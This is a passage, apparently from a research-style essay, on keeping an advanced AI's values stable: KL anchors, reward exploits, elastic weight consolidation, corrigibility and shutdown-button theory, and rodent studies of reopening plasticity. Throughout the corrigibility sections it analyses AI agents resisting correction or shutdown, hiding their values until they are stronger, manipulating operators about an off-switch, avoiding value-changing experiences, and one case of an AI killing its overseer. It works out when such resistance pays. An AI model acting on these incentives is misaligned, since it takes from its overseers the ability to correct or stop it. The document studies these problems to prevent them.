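Whether such exploits exist depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential curve if the distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential curve if it is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy may be no more useful than the reference policy.

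Suppose an exploit earns a reward of t and the agent uses it with probability 1/t, so that it adds 1 to the average reward however large t is. The reference policy uses the exploit with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Worth of the exploit | How often the agent uses it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 time in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
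| 100 | 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, larger exploits give the same gain for a smaller penalty, so for any β some exploit is large enough to be worth using.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward.

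Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the anchor can raise true quality without limit, but in the earlier result Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The errors were probably not independent, because answers that fool the reward model may also have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

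Light tails in two reward models are weak evidence about an AGI that could overwrite its own reward. Such an AGI could set its reward to any number, so its designers would have no reason to expect a light tail. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but it can misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, where the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

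### Anchoring where the agent ends up

The usual KL penalty compares policies one choice at a time, but in a long task small differences can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated agent that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less at each step stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

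Laidlaw and colleagues propose anchoring the occupancy measure, which describes how often the agent gets into each situation and what it does there. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when an agent does something the reference policy almost never does. If the reference policy used an exploit in one answer per thousand and the agent used it in half its answers, KL would be 2.8 and chi-squared about 249. The penalty uses the square root of chi-squared, about 16.

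The idea was tested in several simulators. The table gives the true reward in three of them, and values closer to zero are better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Flawed reward, no anchor | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Flawed reward, KL anchor on single choices | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
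| Flawed reward, chi-squared anchor on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

Both anchors prevented the disasters that occurred without one. But in the glucose and pandemic simulators, the agent performed about as well with the KL anchor as it had at the start, while the new anchor allowed real improvement. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which can only be found using the true reward, and an AGI's designers would not have that. However, the new anchor seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than the KL anchor.

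Anchoring choices and anchoring situations are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that acts over many steps, as a brain-like AGI would. The mathematical guarantee covers only agents that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches, and an AGI that invented a new technology would soon move beyond those situations.

### Springs on the parameters

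Designers can also anchor a network's parameters instead of its behaviour. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced one way to do this, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses one task when it learns a second. Studies of mice partly inspired the method. When a mouse learns a skill, certain connections between its neurons enlarge. The enlarged connections persist through later learning, and the mouse loses the skill if researchers erase them.

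The method attaches an imaginary spring to each parameter, and makes the spring stiffer if the parameter mattered more to the old task:

loss = loss on the new task + sum over parameters of (λ ÷ 2) × F × (θ − θ_old)²

Here θ is the parameter's current value, θ_old is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the springs. F is the parameter's Fisher information. To estimate it, programmers measure how sharply the log-probability of the right answer responds to a small change in the parameter, square the result, and average the squares over examples from the old task. Near a good solution, F equals the curvature of the old task's loss, so a large F means that moving the parameter would quickly damage the old skill. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples were enough to estimate F in an image-recognition task.

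Suppose a parameter's best value was 1 for the old task and is −1 for the new one, and the new task's loss has a curvature of 1. The parameter settles where the two pulls balance:

θ = (λF − 1) ÷ (λF + 1)

Without a spring, the parameter goes to −1. With a spring of strength λF, it stops at 0 if λF is 1 and at 0.8 if λF is 9. Keeping it at exactly 1 would require a freeze, because no finite spring strength is enough.

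Designers who reset the anchor after each round of training would lose most of its protection. With λF at 9, the first round moves the parameter from 1 to 0.8. If they made 0.8 the new anchor and repeated the training, the parameter would move to 0.62, and if they kept resetting the anchor this way, it would fall below zero by the seventh round. Elastic weight consolidation avoids this by keeping a penalty for every earlier task.

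Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Equally stiff springs on all parameters preserved more of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With stiffness set by F, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With ordinary training, the total score across the ten games never reached 1. With the springs, agents learned several games, though they did not match ten separate networks. The researchers then added noise only where F implied it would make no difference, and it did as much harm as noise in the directions that the springs leave fairly loose. The method therefore underestimates how much some parameters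 matter, and an AGI's values might erode as the parameters it leaves loose change.

The method remains in use, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it for large models. But Parisi and colleagues point out that most methods of this type assume a fixed set of labelled data. In the Atari experiments, the agent also needed a separate component to identify which game it was playing, and an AGI's experience would rarely divide into such distinct tasks.

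### An anchor in the honesty example

The earlier honesty example shows what springs could do for a value function. One agent had weights of 0.5 on "honest" and 0.5 on "not caught", and another had 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the designers anchor each agent's weights at those values, and half of each agent's later experience consists of honest acts and half of undetected lies. The two features always occurred together in early training, so F is the same for both weights. The table shows where each agent's weight on "honest" settles.

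| Strength of the anchor (λF) | Agent that starts at 0.5 | Agent that starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Freeze | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If an undetected lie again brings a side benefit of 0.2, the first agent stays honest when λF is 1 but lies when λF is 0.1. No anchor makes the second agent honest, because an anchor can only hold it near the values it already had. Unlike a frozen agent, both anchored agents could still learn from better evidence later, such as from a supervisor who could detect more of the lies.

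### Training recipes that drop the anchor

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* described the KL penalty in 2025 as apparently the current industry practice. By then, some published recipes for training language models to reason had dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model while keeping it close to its starting point, but that learning long chains of reasoning requires moving far from it. The system also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which removes one source of error that the penalty guarded against.

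Other researchers have also dropped the KL penalty. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) repeats the argument that moving away from the initial model is acceptable in this kind of training. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the DAPO objective, which has no KL term, as its default. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets the penalty to zero in its main experiments. The practice is not universal. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) keeps the penalty for the two established algorithms it uses for comparison, although its own method has none. These are research recipes, and the largest developers may train their main models differently.

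The DAPO objective still limits how fast a policy changes. It anchors the policy to a recent version of itself, giving no further credit once a token's probability has risen by 28% in one round, but training keeps resetting this anchor. If an exploit depended on a single token whose probability rose by 28% each round, that probability would go from 0.001 to more than a half in 26 rounds.

Removing the anchor can also cause problems. In *APO* (2025), a model that handled images and text improved its reasoning faster without a KL penalty and did better at most stages of training. Later its reasoning began to deteriorate, which the paper attributes to forgetting. With the penalty, the model improved more slowly but steadily, and did consistently better on general benchmarks.

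### Whether an anchor would preserve safety training

Later training can erode values as well as skills, as happened when Sam and colleagues trained on harmless maths problems. None of the experiments described here measured whether an anchor prevents this. The result in *APO* is mildly encouraging, but it concerns general ability, not values.

The usual KL penalty could easily miss the loss of a value, because it measures change only on the training prompts. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and further training reduces this to 1%. The KL between the new policy and the old one would be about 4.5 on those requests. If they made up one in 10,000 training prompts, this change would add only 0.00045 to the average KL. If the training prompts were all maths, it would add nothing. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter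 its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

Designers could reduce the problem by including harmful requests among the prompts on which they compute the penalty. With elastic weight consolidation, they could estimate F from examples of safe behaviour, and the penalty on weight changes would then apply whatever the topic of later training. Both methods would protect only the behaviour covered by the examples the designers thought to include.

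### Behaviour can stay still while desires change

Byrnes considers this line of research largely unrelated to his own problem. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he objects that these methods stop behaviour from changing, whereas he wants to stop desires from changing. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been there. That desire may affect what he does one day, but it has not affected anything he has done so far.

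He accepts that the distinction is fuzzy and controversial for language models trained with RLHF. These models have no separate value function that engineers could inspect or anchor, and the same parameters produce everything they do. If a model behaves well across a very wide range of situations, it is hard to say what it would mean for its desires to be bad. For present systems, keeping behaviour stable may be the closest engineers can get to keeping values stable. A brain-like AGI would store its desires separately, so the distinction would be clear.

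The two agents in the honesty example behave identically until they can lie undetected. Until then, the KL divergence between their policies is zero, so a KL anchor would not penalize one for turning into the other.

A KL anchor can also penalise changes that the designers want. For example, if the coffee drinker took a new route because the café had moved, the anchor would penalise this even though only her beliefs had changed.

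Byrnes also objects to any anchor that keeps an AGI to familiar behaviour. He expects an AGI to need unconventional strategies of its own, because he sees no other way to compete with or prevent dangerous, unrestrained AGIs. His argument is weaker for an AGI that only studies problems and advises people, which is the plan he currently favours, though such an AGI would still need new ideas.

Part of the objection does not apply to elastic weight consolidation, because it acts on parameters and designers could apply it to the value function alone. The AGI could then behave in new ways while its desires stayed close to the old ones.

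### Fixed parameters can change their meaning

Anchoring the value function's parameters would still not guarantee that the AGI's values stayed the same, because the value function works on signals from the world-model, which keeps learning. In the earlier example of concept shift, the agent's concept of honesty stretched while its weight on "honest" stayed at 0.5, so an anchor on that weight would have imposed no penalty.

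The same problem can arise without concept shift if the world-model reorganises how it stores information and starts using the same signal for something else.

In the experiments with shuffled digits, the network used largely separate parameters in its early layers but shared the later ones when two tasks shuffled the pixels very differently. The shared layers could serve both tasks because the springs also protected the early layers that fed them. A designer who anchored only the value function would protect the last stage of processing and leave the earlier stages free to change.

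Anchoring the whole world-model would slow the learning that an AGI needs most. A narrower option is to store a set of situations with the values the agent originally gave them, and keep training the value function to reproduce those values. If the signal for "honest" changed its meaning, training on the stored examples would adjust the value function's weights to compensate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that replaying old examples prevents forgetting, but consider it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store has to grow with them. A set of examples about a few important values might be small enough.

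The designers would also need to store each situation as the original sights and sounds and run these through the current world-model each time, because saved world-model signals would go out of date as the world-model changed. Even then, the examples would fix the agent's values only for recorded situations. They would not determine how the agent judged a technology that nobody had yet imagined, which is where Byrnes expects the most serious trouble.

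## Whether an agent with fixed values would resist correction

If a freeze or an anchor preserves a mistaken value, the operators could correct it by editing the value function by hand or switching its learning back on, since setting a learning rate to zero does not prevent people from changing the code. But the agent might try to stop them.

Freezing an agent's values stops experience from changing them but does not in itself make the agent want to keep them. A frozen agent could welcome correction if it already valued being correctable when the freeze began, and an agent that is still learning could resist changes to its current values. However, a freeze can strengthen an agent's reason to resist correction and prevent it from learning not to resist.

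### Judging a correction by present values

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. One is a tendency to protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro expected this of almost all such systems, but allowed for exceptional ones that would want to modify theirs. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it.

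*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent would tend to resist having its goal changed. The agent compares possible futures by its current goal, which usually fares better if the agent keeps pursuing it, so a plan in which it acquires a different goal scores badly. The agent may understand that its programmers meant to give it the other goal, but it learns from this only that they have a reason to interfere, which doesn't raise the plan's score. The argument applies to a brain-like AGI because such an AGI would judge plans with its current value function.

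How the agent acts also depends on its chances. In an invented example, an agent judges by its present values that its future is worth 100 if nobody corrects it, 20 if it accepts a correction, and 10 if it resists and fails. If p is its chance of resisting successfully, resistance is worth

100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

This is more than 20 when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Below that, the agent accepts the correction even though it dislikes it.

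The designers could also make the agent value being correctable, which would give it more reason to accept correction. The table shows how much the agent must value this.

| Chance of resisting successfully | Worth of resisting | Value on being correctable needed for the agent to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | None |
| 50% | 55 | More than 35 |
| 90% | 91 | More than 71 |
| 99% | 99.1 | More than 79.1 |

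Freezing the agent's values makes it harder to choose how much it should value being correctable. Suppose it values this at 40 when its value learning stops. It will then accept correction as long as its chance of resisting successfully is below 56%. Its world-model keeps learning, so it may later find better ways to resist, but it will still value being correctable at 40. The designers therefore have to choose a value large enough for the most capable agent it might become. If value learning were still on, they could keep rewarding the agent for accepting small corrections.

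A frozen agent also has more to lose from correction. An agent that expects experience to change its values anyway might value its uncorrected future at only 60, because its later self will partly pursue other goals. It would need a 20% chance of success for resistance to be worthwhile, compared with 11% for an agent that expects to keep its present values for ever.

Operators may be able to make accepting correction more attractive. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI has less motive to try to defeat humanity if its chance of success is uncertain, and that the key factor is how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. In the example, the operators might edit only the faulty value. If accepting were then worth 50, the agent would need a 44% chance of success before it resisted. This helps less with an AGI that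 is almost certain to win.

The agent could also hide its values until it was stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Soares and colleagues cite, calls this a "treacherous turn". Suppose hiding its values has a 50% chance of leading to a future the agent values at 80 and otherwise leads to one it values at 10. Hiding them is then worth 45 on average, so even an agent with no chance of resisting openly would prefer it to accepting a correction worth less than 45.

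### Why a bonus for accepting is hard to set

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must also be corrigible. An agent that merely lacks the power to resist does not meet this definition.

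They doubt that penalties for deception would produce such an agent. If the agent still gains by misleading its programmers, a penalty encourages it to look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers.

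Soares and colleagues study a simple version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent pursues its ordinary goal unless someone presses the button, after which it is rewarded for shutting down. They prove that if this reward is too low, the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will do so to make a press more likely.

Suppose an agent's ordinary work is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that the button will be pressed. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90% by manipulating its programmers. Manipulation reduces the value of its work to 95 if the button isn't pressed, but loses the agent nothing if it is.

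| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 300 | 200 | 115.5 | 279.5 |

The agent leaves the programmers alone only if the reward is between about 89 and 101. An agent that wanted to be shut down could be dangerous, because it might deliberately do something harmful to make people shut it down.

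A fixed reward would not stay in the safe range if the agent became more capable. If its work became worth 150 while the reward stayed at 100, leaving the programmers alone would be worth 125, and making a press less likely would be worth 140.5. Freezing the value the agent places on shutting down doesn't keep the balance that made it safe, because what the agent can achieve with its other values keeps changing.

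One response is to adjust the reward so that it always equals what the agent expects to lose by shutting down. The agent is then indifferent to whether the off-switch is pressed. Armstrong's method for making agents indifferent to changes in their values is based on this idea. But an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain the off-switch, and in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes notes that it apparently wouldn't repair the switch if it broke.

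### Wanting a certain future, or wanting to act a certain way

The argument for resistance is strongest when an agent cares about the distant future. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is years into a disarmament project that is going well. Somebody offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses, because the project would fail without his motivation.

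A preference about how one acts now doesn't give an agent the same reason to resist correction. If an agent wants to follow its operators' current instructions, and they instruct it to accept a change in its values, it wants to accept. The change may remove that preference, but the agent wasn't trying to ensure that it would follow instructions later.

Byrnes expects any effective AGI to have some preferences about the future, since it could hardly carry out long projects without them. He thinks it could also have preferences about other things, as people do. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* he sketches an AI that prefers a future with many paperclips. The AI scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to remove the AI's corrigibility would score very poorly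 on human control.

The goal that humans "remain in control" also covers the time before the final outcome, whereas an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over now and hand power back much later.

A commenter objects that this still leaves the AI a reason to manipulate people. If the AI most prefers a history in which nobody presses the off-switch, and next prefers one in which someone presses it and the AI turns off, it would try to prevent anyone from wanting to press it. The commenter thinks the preference should be about what would happen if a person tried to turn the AI off, whether or not anyone does.

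Byrnes has since become less hopeful about mixing the two kinds of preference. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), he worries that preferences about the future will eventually override the other kind. An AGI that wanted people to feel pleasure, and also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually shift the norms until keeping everyone on drugs was acceptable, without ever having to break one. He is unsure, and says the combination might turn out fine.

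Byrnes also doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to forbid it. An AGI could avoid correction by talking its operators out of it, and sometimes it would be right to, because they might have misunderstood something. One suggestion is to penalise the AGI for making people want anything different from what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but this would also penalise telling people a plain fact that changes what they want. Another is to build an AGI that doesn't care what people conclude, but Byrnes thinks such an AGI couldn't explain anything difficult, since a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.

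His explanation is that people think of manipulation as interference with someone's free will, which they imagine to be uncaused. An AGI that modelled people very well would see causes behind all their desires, and the distinction between advising and manipulating them might make less and less sense to it. Through this kind of concept shift, a frozen agent might keep a strong preference against manipulating people long after its idea of manipulation had stopped making sense.

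People sometimes accept changes in their desires. Byrnes points out that many are happy with how their desires have changed over the decades and feel wiser. They also fear being brainwashed, and some young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. A cynic might say that people approve of the changes afterwards because they had no choice. Byrnes still thinks the human example shows that even smart, ambitious and self-aware agents need not always resist, though he regards resistance as a very strong default. The human example is weaker evidence about a frozen AGI, which would have no experience of growing into new values and coming to approve of them.

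### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

An agent might accept correction because it isn't sure what it should be doing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

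If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because the person lets it carry out a good plan and stops a bad one. The off-switch protects the robot from its own mistakes, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

People make mistakes too, which weakens the robot's reason to wait. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −10, and switching off 0.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
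|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these numbers, the robot prefers to wait only if it is more likely than the person to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. This result isn't always bad. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

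Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. An AGI would also lose more value by deferring, because it would have many actions to choose from.

A freeze could remove this reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can learn nothing more about its goal behaves as if it were certain that the goal was the average of the possibilities it considers. An agent with a frozen value function is in roughly that position. It might learn from the supervisor's objection that she is unhappy, but it could not learn that its value function was wrong.

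The designers could avoid this by fixing a different value, which is to do what the supervisor wants. The agent would learn what she wants through its world-model, which keeps learning after the freeze, so the freeze would not remove its uncertainty about what she wants. But the agent would gradually become less uncertain, and would stop deferring to her once it thought it was less likely to be wrong than she was.

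An agent that is unsure what a person wants might also try to find out from sources other than that person's decisions. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide. Byrnes describes an extreme case in which the AI resists shutdown, kills its overseer and takes her brain apart to find out exactly what she would have preferred.

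### When the agent is wrong about what it is uncertain about

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns a person's goal by interacting with her.)

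In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky action's actual value. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The AI doesn't know that its code might contain this error.

An AI with the error always takes the risky action, because both values it considers possible are higher than 1. The person can object, but the objection only helps the AI decide between 2 and 54. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, since the AI values being off at 0. In 5% of cases the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the person would do better not to use the AI.

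Soares and colleagues had described the same weakness informally. They imagined an agent whose goal was to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers expected to correct it by telling it when they were dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but it would resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

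Carey then forces the AI to obey shutdown instructions in code, whatever its values. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. This works only if the AI can't avoid situations where the instruction reaches it, because a faulty AI will avoid them if it can. Carey tries compensating the AI for the loss, so that it is indifferent once it reaches such a situation. Small incentives then decide the result. The AI submits if avoiding the shutdown button would leave it slightly worse off, but escapes if it can gain slightly, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

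Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that the designers have verified. An off-switch is meant to work when everything else has failed, but an agent that defers to humans because it is uncertain about their goals does so only when its whole account of those goals is good enough. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports some debate over whether it is a strength or a flaw that such an agent treats shutdown as evidence about its reward.

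*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respect shutdown requests if several demanding assumptions hold. One is that the person never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better, which would be false of a supervisor who stopped an AGI out of excessive caution. Another is that the agent knows everything the person has observed, which would be false if she stopped it because of something she had heard in confidence.

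Even if an agent is uncertain and defers to people when its value learning stops, Carey's result means that the designers would also have to check that it considers the right values possible. If it doesn't, learning more about the world may only make it more confident in the wrong ones.

### Avoiding experiences that would change it

An agent whose value learning is still on can protect its values without opposing anyone, as Byrnes does by avoiding cigarettes. In the earlier calculation, suppose an experience would change the agent's values enough to reduce the value of its future from 100 to 20, while avoiding the experience would reduce it only to 99. Resisting the operators was risky, but to avoid the experience the agent only has to do something else that day.

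Whether the result is good depends on the agent's values. In the earlier honesty example, continued learning eventually made both agents dishonest. An agent that valued honesty and had some foresight could predict this and never try an undetected lie, so its honesty might last without any freeze. But an agent that cared mainly about not getting caught could likewise avoid a new supervisor whose rewards would have taught it to be honest.

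The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar. Byrnes finds the term's negative tone misleading, since the agent may be protecting values its programmers like. The agent always considers the avoidance good, since it wouldn't do it otherwise.

An AGI would also have more direct ways to control how its desires change. It could change its own learning rates, or build a successor that started as a copy of itself but had different code for updating desires. People have little experience of this because brain surgery is far harder than editing software. An agent might also want to prevent a change but be unable to.

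An agent whose values are frozen has no motive to avoid experiences that might otherwise change them. It could therefore enter situations that an unfrozen agent would refuse. This is an advantage if its values are good, since it need not give up useful work to protect them. If its values are bad, ordinary experience no longer has any chance of correcting them, and any correction has to come from an intervention that the agent can anticipate. If the operators sometimes switched value learning back on, the agent would again have a reason to be careful about what it experienced during those periods.

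### Goals that leave room for correction

Developers already ask their models to accept correction. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and in its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of their own. Both instructions concern how a model acts now more than what future it should bring about, and preferences of that kind conflict least with correction. But such guidance does not ensure that models follow it, and in experiments language models have acted to preserve their values under retraining.

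Recent theory tries to design an agent's goals so that it accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise the total of a single reward. They can shut down, which earns nothing from then on, or tamper with their reward, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proves that no single reward function for such agents can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility in every situation it considers.

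The paper's alternative is to give the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety above the task. In the resistance example, the designers would not have to work out that being correctable must be worth more than 71. The agent would compare its plans on safety first, so it would reject a plan to resist correction however much reward that plan gained on the task.

Two plans will rarely have exactly the same safety score, so an agent that gives safety strict priority might give up any amount of useful work for a tiny improvement in that score, unless the designers told it to ignore small differences. A brain-like AGI would also need code that checked a thought's safety score before its general value. In Byrnes's design, a separate Thought Assessor might supply the safety score, but it would have to learn what counts as accepting correction. If it learned the wrong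 thing and the designers then froze it, the agent would put the mistaken score ahead of everything else it wanted.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the course of events from start to shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-day trajectory to another, but has no preference between a ten-day trajectory and a twenty-day one. Thornley proves that, under certain further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

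An invented example shows why such an agent would not spend resources to avoid shutdown. The agent can achieve 10 if people shut it down early and 100 if they shut it down late. Resisting would use up resources and reduce these amounts to 5 and 95, but it would raise the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't resist | 10 | 100 | 19 |
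| Resist | 5 | 95 | 86 |

An ordinary agent goes by the last column and resists. Thornley's agent ignores the change in probability and compares the plans within each length. Resisting is worse at both lengths, so the agent doesn't resist. Thornley argues that such an agent could still be useful, because it cares about doing its work well for however long it runs.

The proposal concerns shutdown, which is different from correcting a value. If the operators change what an agent wants but leave it running for just as long, the corrected and uncorrected trajectories have the same length, so the agent may prefer one to the other and resist the change. The operators could try to avoid this by shutting the agent down and editing its values while it is off. That would work only if the agent treated the shutdown as the end of the trajectory and did not care what its edited successor did.

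## Reopening a closed period to correct values

Even an agent that accepts correction may be hard to correct, because whatever keeps its values from changing also keeps its operators from teaching it better ones. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with adults whose amblyopia went untreated in childhood. They have found several ways to restore plasticity in adult brains, mostly in rats and mice.

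### Repairing sight in adult rats

One method uses the enzyme mentioned earlier, which breaks down sugar chains in perineuronal nets. *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex* (2002) reports that when researchers treated adult rats with this enzyme and then closed one eye, the visual cortex shifted towards the open eye, as it would in a young animal. In this case, the restored plasticity allowed a bad experience to cause harm that it would not have caused in an untreated adult.

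A later experiment used the enzyme to repair the vision of adult rats that had grown up with one eye closed. The researchers gave them the enzyme, opened the closed eye and closed the good one. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* (Nabel and Morishita, 2013) reports that the balance between the eyes recovered completely and that the rats' sight became sharper.

Fluoxetine (Prozac) can have a similar effect. *The antidepressant fluoxetine restores plasticity in the adult visual cortex* (Maya-Vetencourt, 2008) found that the drug reduced inhibition in the visual cortex of adult rats and increased the growth factor BDNF. The rats took it for four weeks. When the researchers closed one eye on day 21, the cortex began to respond more to the open eye. Treated rats that already had amblyopia recovered sight in the weak eye when the researchers closed the good one.

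Castrén, one of the researchers, stresses in an article from Jagiellonian University that rats given fluoxetine alone, without an eye-patch, saw no better with the weak eye.

Diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, prevented fluoxetine's effects when the researchers delivered it to the cortex. It is a benzodiazepine, the type of drug that opened the critical period in the mutant mice described earlier, so the same type of drug can start the period in a young animal and keep it from reopening in an adult. Other researchers gave fluoxetine to adult rats and were surprised to find that it favoured mature forms of the receptors in a new combination, rather than restoring the chemistry of a young cortex. A reopened circuit may therefore learn differently from how it did the first time.

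Some methods need no drug. Adult mice regain plasticity after a stay in darkness, when the return of light activates an enzyme that breaks down the material around neurons. In mice that lack Lynx1, a molecule that limits plasticity, ordinary experience can be enough for repair. According to Nabel and Morishita, when these mice had one eye closed for a long time, they recovered normal sight after it was reopened, without having the good eye closed.

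### Old fears and new ones

Erasing a learned fear is closer to correcting a value. Young rats seem to erase a fear during extinction, but in adults the fear often returns. *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009) links this change to the nets that form in the amygdala.

The researchers injected the enzyme into the amygdala of adult mice, taught them to fear a signal, and began extinction two or three days later. The fear faded as quickly as in young mice. Several weeks later, the treated mice showed no fear of the signal or of the place where they had learned it, while much of the fear had returned in untreated mice.

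The treatment did not work if the mice learned the fear first and got the enzyme afterwards, just before extinction. Nabel and Morishita infer that the nets affect how the brain initially stores a fear, so removing them later does not make an old fear erasable.

Fluoxetine also helped adult mice erase fears permanently, but in the experiment that Nabel and Morishita describe, the mice had been taking it for three weeks before they learned the fear. Nabel and Morishita cite evidence that extinction erases a fear only if it begins within about three days of the frightening event.

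The enzyme did not help with fears learned before the treatment. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct an AGI by reopening its value learning, because the agent would also have learned the mistaken value earlier. The eye experiments are more encouraging, because the treatment repaired damage from early in life. Together, the results suggest that whether reopening can correct an old fault depends on the circuit and how it stored what it learned.

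Removing the nets can also put useful memories at risk. Rats need intact nets in part of the visual cortex to recall an old fear of a visual signal, but not to recall a recent one. Removing nets in the auditory cortex impairs the learning of new fears.

Healthy brains may avoid this danger by loosening the nets only briefly. *Cerebellar plasticity and associative memories are controlled by perineuronal nets* (2020) reports that the nets in part of the mouse cerebellum thin out while the animal learns to blink at a signal, and thicken again once it has learned. An AGI's operators could copy this by keeping the reopening short and limiting it to the value they want to change.

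### A critical period for liking company

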